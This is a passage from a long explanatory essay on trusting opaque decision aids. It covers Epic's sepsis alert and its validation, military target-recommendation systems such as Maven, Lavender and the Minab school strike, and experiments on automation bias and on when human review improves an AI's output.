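In the last row, an alert meant almost nothing, because 5% of all patients had sepsis anyway.

If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders enter the patient's record and can raise the score the model calculates from it. If the patient meets the formal criteria an hour later, the alert looks like a successful prediction, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage. Clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria in 85% of the sepsis cases, and the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input.

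Leakage may not explain the whole drop. Fewer test results are available early in a stay, which Kamran and colleagues tried to allow for in further analyses. They also used the highest score from each stay. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for 86 hours, so their scores had plenty of time to peak, whereas those with sepsis typically met the criteria within five hours. This could push the AUROC below 0.5 even if the scores contained some useful information. Epic responded, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the same model.

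### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. This version combines many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors of the ones before it. It uses Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. It is harder to follow than a weighted sum but more accurate.

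Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four health systems. Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 test. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The table gives their results as approximate numbers per 1,000 visits, with the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

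| Health system | Threshold | Patients with sepsis | Of these, flagged | All patients flagged | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 41 | 25 | 190 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 64 | 38 | 150 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 35 | 21 | 80 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 18 | 11 | 50 | 20% |

At Michigan the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, up from 33% in 2021, and the share of correct alerts was about the same. The comparison is rough because the two tests defined sepsis differently and the later one included emergency patients who went home. The new figures also leave out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, because those patients developed sepsis in their first hour, before a complete blood count was available, and the model gives no reliable score for them.

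Staff at all four systems could see the alerts during the test, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Sepsis-3 counts only patients for whom someone has ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert can appear correct because it prompted those orders. The recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the new version for more than five months in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores, at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all patients. Of those alerts, 11% were right, and no threshold made an alert more likely to be right than wrong.

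The second version also seems to depend less on clinicians' suspicions. In the four-system test, accuracy fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when researchers measured it against the moment clinicians first acted. Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss before treatment began. But the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors often request when they suspect sepsis. One measure of precision improved in the same analysis, but their conclusion that there was no significant loss is probably too generous.

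Hospitals have been slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the new version and more than 100 still used the original.

### Did patients do better?

Accurate sepsis predictions don't help patients if staff ignore them or would have acted just as soon without them. An alert that is usually wrong can still help if checking a patient takes little time and catching a case early matters a great deal.

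The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published in print in early 2022, before Epic released the second version. The alert went to pharmacists as well as to the clinicians treating the patient. MetroHealth reported that when staff could see the alert, flagged patients received antibiotics sooner and, on average, spent more days alive and out of hospital. Randomisation makes this much stronger evidence than a simple comparison over time. But the trial covered only one department, the hospital itself announced the results, and "days alive and out of hospital" can improve because patients go home sooner, even if no more of them survive.

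Evidence on deaths alone is weaker. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study, based on billing codes, that found 44% lower odds of dying of sepsis in hospital after the alert was introduced. But an alert can lead staff to record milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. For example, suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die, a rate of 20%. If staff then also record 50 patients with milder illness, 2 of whom die, the rate falls to about 15%, although the same people have died.

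Neither of the large 2026 evaluations measured the new version's effect on deaths, but both measured how early its warnings came. The median at the four health systems ranged from 1.9 to 10.3 hours before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria. Doctors may want to act even earlier. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. However, judging written cases is easier than picking out the same patients on a busy ward.

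### What US rules require

In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must meet four criteria. The fourth is that health professionals can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't ask makers for the formula, but according to the law firm Frier Levitt, it recommends that they state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm.

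The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. It had previously dealt with time-critical decisions under a different criterion, but now says that software intended for them might not allow independent review at all, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). This makes sense, because an explanation is of little use to someone who has no time to read it. Covington adds that the agency's overall approach is unchanged and that it still hasn't defined "time-critical". A nurse usually has longer to decide than a Patriot missile crew, which may have only a minute, but hours matter in sepsis, so it is unclear whether a sepsis alert could meet the criterion for independent review. The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A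 Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

Since the start of 2025, a separate rule has required developers who supply predictive tools as part of federally certified electronic health records software to provide a "model card" describing how they developed, trained and tested each tool. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), which the federal office for health information technology (ASTP/ONC) proposed on 22 December 2025, would remove this requirement. The office cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The comment period was due to end on 27 February 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised developers to keep their disclosures while the proposal was pending.

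The office may be right that model cards make little difference at the bedside, where few nurses are likely to read one. They are more useful to the people who choose software for a hospital or check how it performs. But a card that Epic filled in with its own figures in 2018 would have listed an AUROC of at least 0.76. Disclosure would have helped a hospital ask better questions, but the hospital would still have needed an independent test.

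### The formula or local figures?

The formula has some uses. An analyst who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have suspected label leakage without testing the alert on any patients. Knowing which inputs raised a particular score can also help a clinician. If the score rose because a colleague ordered antibiotics, the alert adds no new information, but if it rose because of a drop in blood pressure that nobody had noticed, the clinician has a reason to check the patient.

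But a nurse who had the weights would still not have known how many alerts were false or how many cases the model missed, because those figures vary between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. To catch 60% of cases, the second version needed an alert threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a score of 20 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

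Someone deciding whether to act on an alert would probably find a few local facts more useful than the formula: about one in five alerts at this hospital is correct, four in ten sepsis cases never trigger one, and there is no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Hospitals would need to update these figures as their patients and practices change, and to say which definition of sepsis they used. Dutta and colleagues counted 2.9% of visits as sepsis under Sepsis-3, but only 1.2% under the definition behind US hospital quality reporting, so the same alerts would be correct less often under the second definition.

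Epic now supports local testing and said, in a statement reported by Vaidya, that validating and customising models locally was consistent with its guidance to customers. But a small hospital may have no data scientist to do this work. An editorial published with the 2021 study warned that more complex models could make local checks too difficult, and that developers would then have to publish their results or share data and code. The silent trial at Mass General Brigham suggests that complexity need not prevent a check, since the researchers only had to compare stored scores with the patients' later outcomes.

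## AI systems that recommend military targets

Researchers could test Epic's sepsis alert without understanding it, because hospitals eventually learn which patients had sepsis. AI systems that recommend military targets are much harder to check. Nobody can fully explain how their models reach an output, armed forces keep most of their test results secret, and after a strike it may never become clear who was killed. Two programmes are partly public: Israel's, which includes the tools Gospel and Lavender, and the United States' Maven Smart System.

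### From sensor to strike

The process starts with raw intelligence such as drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and written reports. Computer vision models trained on large numbers of images mark objects that look like vehicles, weapons or people. The software combines these detections with other information about the same place or person and suggests a target. According to NDTV's *War In The Time Of AI*, Maven attaches a confidence score to each potential target and, once the target is confirmed, suggests weapons and ranks the options for a strike. A person gives the final order, as in the Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

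An operator cannot assume that a confidence score of 90% means nine in ten such detections are correct unless testers have compared the scores with real cases in conditions like the operator's. A model trained on images of desert roads might give equally high scores in a snow-covered town and be wrong far more often.

Detecting an object is also different from knowing whose it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts an example from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In October 2019, while American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home. If so, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was to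 treat it as hostile. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The public learned of Maven's part only in 2026.

### Why nobody can read the model

Armed forces have used computers to support decisions since the 1970s. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the early programs relied on intricate decision trees that experts wrote by hand. An engineer could follow the branches to see why a program had made a recommendation. Developers of a learned model show it examples instead of writing rules, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the examples.

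In the Norden bombsight, the distance of a roller from the centre of a disc represented one quantity in a formula. Individual numbers in a learned model usually have no such meaning. The designers know how they trained the model and can print out every number, but they can't turn the printout into a rule for what the model classifies as a missile launcher.

Thom Hawkins, who works on AI for the US Army, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute that one soldier expected to "get punched in the face" if he recommended a plan to a commander because a computer had recommended it. Hawkins discusses two grounds for trusting a tool, that it is reliable and that its users understand it well enough to predict its output. Users who can't predict the output depend on evidence of reliability, which is hard to get for large language models because they may answer the same question differently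 each time. NDTV reports that one of these models, Anthropic's Claude, is central to Maven.

### The allegations about Gospel and Lavender

Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender recommends people. Most public claims about how the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used these systems come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) repeated the main allegations but could not verify them.

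By these accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. Wood and colleagues, who also rely mainly on such interviews, give patterns of phone calls, social media connections and frequent changes of address as examples. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list had as many as 37,000 names. The dataset reportedly included some civil defence workers. If the developers used them as examples of militants, the model would have learned to give high scores to people with habits and contacts like theirs.

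Abraham's sources said the army knew that Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one of them said human reviewers were often only a "rubber stamp". The source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target to make sure it was male, which would not reveal whether a male target was a civilian. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

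If a tenth of the list was wrong, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it should not have been there. The number killed by mistake would also depend on how many people on the list the IDF attacked and how many errors the reviewers caught.

The meaning of "90% accurate" is also unclear. Suppose a population of two million includes 35,000 militants, and a model classifies 90% of each group correctly. It would list 31,500 militants and 196,500 civilians, so 86% of the people listed would be civilians. The reported list was far shorter, so the figure probably means that someone checked a sample of the names and judged nine out of ten to be militants, though those judgements may themselves have been wrong.

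The Conversation also cites claims that Habsora generated targets "almost automatically", and that a third system, "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families. If the third system worked as alleged, a mistaken name on the list could endanger a whole household.

Human Rights Watch (2024) warned about tools that use phone locations to estimate how many civilians are in an area. Israel had cut Gaza's power lines, so many people could not charge their phones. If half the phones in a district are dead, a tool that estimates population by counting active phones will miss about half the people unless someone corrects for this. A commander could wrongly conclude that the area was nearly empty.

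### The Israeli military's account

The IDF rejected the main allegations in a reply to the Guardian. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict who might be one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The IDF said that commanders must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive.

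In a longer description, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) says that Habsora combines large datasets and suggests physical objects that are more likely to have a military connection. The IDF first used it in an operation in 2021. An analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. Officers from other professions then add their assessments, and an operational commander, rather than the analysts who identify targets, decides whether to strike. According to the IDF, a suggestion from Habsora or an entry in Lavender can never be the sole basis for identifying a target.

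The IDF says that both tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of errors, but its description includes no error rates. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported a similar claim by the military, that Gospel helped it find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties. It also reported critics' view that the system was "unproven at best". By then Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in just over two months.

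The IDF and Abraham's sources contradict each other on whether Lavender rated people. Their accounts of human review could both be partly right, because the IDF describes what its rules require and the sources described what they did early in the war. An analyst who is supposed to examine each suggestion independently may still spend only 20 seconds on it when the list is long.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the IDF also does not deny that technology increased the number of targets. An article reproduced by the AI Incident Database quotes an earlier IDF statement acknowledging "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". Records of how long analysts spent on each suggestion, and how many they rejected, would do much to settle the dispute. The IDF could publish these totals without revealing how the tools work.

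### Maven in service

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 with Google, which pulled out in 2018 after protests about its involvement. Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which combines feeds and models in one program. The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

Use of Maven grew quickly during the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered officials to make Maven a formal, long-term programme by the end of September.

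*US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a new licence gave every Marine Corps command, including the reserves, access to Maven from 1 October. The Marines put training materials on a secure website and encouraged each command to appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven. They planned to publish further guidance separately, so commands had access before they had all of it.

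Officials usually describe Maven's success in numbers of targets. They say it helped the US military identify and bomb more than 2,000 in the first 96 hours of the war and strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. These counts don't show how many of the targets were correct.

Neither Harper nor Terrill reports an error rate for Maven's suggestions. People should review those suggestions alongside other intelligence before a strike, so the rate would not equal the share of strikes that hit the wrong target, but it would show how many errors the review has to catch. If, for example, 200 of every 1,000 suggestions were wrong, reviewers who caught 95% of the errors would still let 10 through.

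There is also little evidence on whether Maven has made strikes safer for civilians. Manson reports that the US military introduced Maven's models in Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi found that civilian harm in Somalia then increased, and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. This does not show that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes that used it is classified, and commanders may have attacked more often, or under looser rules, for other reasons. The man who led Maven's integration told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

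### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. UN and Iranian officials had earlier put the death toll at 168 or more (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*).

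The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. The school had its own entrance and a playground, and it operated openly.

Public knowledge of the targeting process comes mostly from a Bloomberg report that quotes unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation. Many newspapers have repeated the report, but their stories are not independent confirmation. By this account, the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

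The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Target lists had taken staff hours to prepare in earlier conflicts, but Maven helped them do much of the work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had lost staff to cuts, reviewed the site.

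Palantir denied that it was responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was to blame. After the strike, the company added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter said these functions had already found some anomalies.

None of this establishes that an AI model chose the school or misread an image of it. Maven may only have passed on a wrong entry that people had made years before. Planners using an older process would have started from the same entry, but with hours to spend on a list, they might have looked at a recent picture and seen the playground. If the officials are right, Maven contributed by speeding up the work and giving staff the false impression that something was checking the data.

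Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did not know about a function that their aircraft had. Some of Central Command's staff had a different problem, because they relied on Maven to check for old data, which it apparently did not do. They needed to know about that gap, and when someone had last confirmed what the building was. An explanation of the model's inner workings would not have helped them.

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission called the strike an indiscriminate attack and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The White House said the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". In mid-October the Pentagon said its own investigation was still under way, but other officials said it had been almost complete for months. Advisers to the defence secretary planned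 to withhold the report until at least after the November elections.

### Two kinds of opacity at once

Outsiders can't find a fault in a classified target recommender by inspecting the model, or see the test results that would show how often it is wrong. By contrast, submariners could take a dud torpedo apart, and hospitals can compare sepsis scores with their patients' outcomes.

Even when makers publish a number, it may not measure how often the system makes mistakes. Wood and colleagues give the example of a South Korean anti-tank missile whose image recognition was trained on more than 800,000 frames, which they calculate is less than ten hours of film. The missile's error rate can't be worked out from the amount of training data, however large.

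Operators may know more about a system's errors than the public does. If Abraham's sources are right, Israeli officers knew Lavender's approximate error rate and approved its suggestions anyway. Knowing that on average about 10% of the names are wrong helps an analyst only if they have the time and independent evidence to find out which ones. The strikes also provide poor feedback on the system's accuracy. If the only evidence that a dead man was a militant is that the system listed him, counting him as a success makes the system look accurate whether or not it is.

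### Speed, errors and time to review

The best argument for these tools is the volume of intelligence. Officials told Terrill's publication that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 20,000 people, each covering 300 pages a day. A warning like the one the analyst recorded in 2019 is easy to lose in so much material, and software that connects it to the right target could save lives. Palantir added checks after Minab to try to make such connections.

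Software may also make fewer mistakes than a tired or angry analyst. An Israeli soldier quoted by the London Review of Books said, "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," and added that "the machine did it coldly". The hope is reasonable, but the soldier's trust doesn't show that the software is more accurate. Testing that would require giving the same cases to analysts with and without the tool and checking both sets of answers against the truth. The kind of error matters as well as the number. Different analysts tend to make different mistakes, while a model can repeat one mistake in every similar case, much as a whole bomber formation missed when its leader aimed badly.

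The main argument against these tools is that a person's approval may mean little. Wood and colleagues worry that target recommendations let people offload decisions about who lives or dies, and that the way software presents a suggestion may make them more likely to accept it. Producing targets faster makes the problem worse if the number of reviewers stays the same.

However, an armed force that saves thousands of hours on finding targets can choose to use some of them for checking. Checking 1,000 targets for 30 minutes each would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. The analysts would need the right training and access to current intelligence, but 63 is a small number compared with Maven's 100,000 users.

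### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, adequate training and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

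The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and it sets no minimum time for review. Its strictest provisions concern weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input. Maven falls outside that category because it proposes targets and people decide whether to attack them, even if they approve its suggestions almost automatically. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said during the war that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. The reports about Minab are consistent with his statement, but they raise the question of how much those humans had checked.

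In October 2026, Congress was considering whether to require more disclosure. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it. The Senate's draft would require the release of that report and of other investigations into civilian harm.

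## Experiments on relying on aids that cannot be checked

The armed forces that use Maven and Habsora rely on people to review the systems' suggestions. Measuring how many errors this review catches is hard in a war but possible in an experiment, because the researchers choose in advance which advice will be wrong.

### When a reviewer improves on the aid

Suppose an aid is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors but also wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers. Together they are right in this share of cases:

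a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

For example, suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects 30% of its errors but overrides 5% of its right answers. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 30 errors and overrides 45 right answers. Together they get 885 cases right, 15 fewer than the aid alone.

Review raises the score only if d/f is greater than a/(1 − a). For an aid that is right 90% of the time, a/(1 − a) is 9, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as to reject a right one. The threshold is 1.5 for an aid that is right 60% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time. If a buyer improves the aid but gives the reviewer no better evidence, review may eventually lower the score.

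The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, but they often aren't. If letting an error through does twice as much harm as rejecting a right answer, the reviewer in the example prevents 60 units of harm and causes 45, so the review is worthwhile. The formula also assumes that someone who rejects a wrong answer will find the right one. This is true when there are only two options, such as friend or enemy, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one.

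### Obeying a monitor that could be wrong

The founding experiment on automation bias, reported by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and had to press a button when, for example, a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had the computer's help. These students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

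Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students who had the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges and map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

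Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) argued that the results should set off "alarm bells" about modern cockpits. But the monitor was right about the other 88 events, and students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100, against 83.7 for those without it. A student who always obeyed it would have scored 88. In the formula's terms, the students failed to act on about 5.6% of its correct prompts and avoided 47% of its errors. That gives a d/f of a little over 8, just above the 7.3 needed for an aid that is right 88% of the time. So the monitor helped overall if every event mattered equally, but in a real cockpit a single serious event can kill a pilot who could safely miss many minor ones.

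On average, the students guessed that the monitor announced 81% of events, but it actually announced 94%. Students who felt they could hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map to the monitor made more errors.

Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Some worked with a co-pilot, who shared the monitoring but also had to solve multiplication problems. Some saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. In training, the researchers told one group that they must check every instruction, and taught another about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Only the teaching about errors made a significant difference. Students who received it obeyed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else, probably because no instruction appeared to remind them to check.

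### Cadets and the public

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested advice by giving 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the person could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice would be right.

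Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate was 25% among people with a modest background and 16% among those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them careful.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. The average participant also had little reason to insist on their first answer, having got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Few people were at the top of the index of AI background, which runs from 0 to 1, and three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31. The estimate of 16% therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve that the researchers fitted to everyone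 else.

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. This time they measured how often people followed wrong AI advice, using only the easier rounds, in which people could check the aircraft's features themselves. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and other differences, they estimated that the cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. The paper also gives unadjusted figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which are lower apparently because they include rounds in which the AI was right.

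The researchers suggest that military education and experience with AI made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice. But the cadets differed from the public in many ways, including getting 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the public, and taking the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. In the researchers' statistical model, neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, but being a cadet did. Something about the cadets' selection or training may have helped them, but the experiment can't identify what it was.

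It is also unclear whether the cadets were better at telling right advice from wrong. They changed their answers less often than the public did, whether the adviser was an AI or a human, and a person who rarely changes an answer rejects good advice as well as bad. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45% of rounds for both groups, but this seems to include everyone who kept their answer after correct advice, even if that answer was already right, so the figure doesn't show how often the cadets rejected good advice.

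### Does an explanation help?

An explanation can make people trust an aid more without helping them judge it. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students who saw an aid make mistakes came to distrust it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation made them trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve trust.

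In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied how seeing a model's workings affects the people using it. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how much the model added for each bathroom or square foot, while others saw only its estimate. Everyone got the same estimates, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

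People who saw the workings of a simple two-input model were better at predicting its estimates, but on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the estimates of an eight-input model. In the first two experiments, most people would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's estimates.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its estimate by $700,000, probably far more than they were worth in such a small apartment. People who could see the amount added per bathroom stayed closer to the inflated estimate than people who couldn't, even though seeing it might have helped them notice the problem. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself.

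In the fourth experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the model's estimate more than participants who saw no warning. Among those warned, people who could see the model's workings no longer did significantly worse than people who couldn't. The warning directed attention to the case where the model was likely to fail, without explaining how the model worked. To give such warnings, designers need a way to recognise unusual cases, which is harder for drone video than for a list of rooms.

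Knowing how the model worked still helped the researchers, who chose the odd apartments by looking for ones the model would overvalue. An analyst could use the sepsis alert's formula in a similar way. The apartment experiments used only one kind of model and ordinary members of the public, and an expert with more time might make better use of the same information.

According to Kahn and colleagues, a 2025 review similarly found that the best designs encourage users to think critically and check the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

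### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary.

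On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54. Neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

The table compares Skitka's flight task with two tasks from one experiment in the review. Those two tasks used the same interface and equally accurate AI.

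| Task | Aid alone | Person alone | Together | d/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 2.7 |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Simulated flight | 88% | 84% | 89% | 7.3 |

To raise the score on the bird task from the AI's 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of its errors, and more if they also overrode some of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who judged hotel reviews were right only 55% of the time on their own, so they had little basis for deciding when the AI was wrong.

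This is awkward for anyone who buys an aid because it outperforms its operators and then relies on those operators to catch its mistakes. In nearly all the experiments, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Dividing the task between people and AI might work better, but only three experiments tried it. In those, the combination did slightly better than people or AI alone, though with so few results the difference could easily be due to chance.

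Results also varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular aid will perform. The AI systems tested are several years old. The formula suggests that people would find it harder to improve on newer, more accurate systems by reviewing their output, unless they also get better evidence about when the systems are wrong.

### Stated accuracy, past errors and deciding first

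Telling people that an aid is reliable makes some of them follow it more. Horowitz and Kahn described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The first description made people a little under two percentage points more likely to change their answers. It nearly doubled how often the West Point cadets changed theirs, but made almost no difference to the young people Kahn and colleagues compared them with.

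Paying attention to testing is sensible, but it could not improve anyone's score in these experiments, because the researchers made the advice equally likely to be right under either description. Even a correct figure for overall accuracy doesn't show people which answers to reject. If they just override the aid less often, they spoil fewer right answers but also correct fewer errors. To raise d/f, they need information about which cases the aid is likely to get wrong, such as a warning that it often fails when an aircraft's tail is hidden.

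Seeing an aid make errors also affects how people use it. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people showed more automation bias with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users of a good aid may therefore be the least prepared for its failures. But the students studied by Dzindolet and colleagues distrusted even reliable aids after seeing errors.

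Practice probably has to include the kind of failure users need to catch. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the actual prices of ten ordinary apartments, so they could see how far the model was usually off. That did not prepare them for an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. None of these experiments ran a fair test of practice with failures, which would train one group on cases like this, give another group the same amount of ordinary practice, and compare how many new errors each group caught and how many right answers it rejected.

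Asking people to decide before they see the advice is more promising. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 people to estimate all the prices before they learned there was a model. Afterwards, people who could see how the model worked corrected its errors as well as those who couldn't. They may have noticed the strange apartments before the model's numbers could distract them. However, the researchers had also shortened the training and removed some questions, so the change in order may not fully explain the result.

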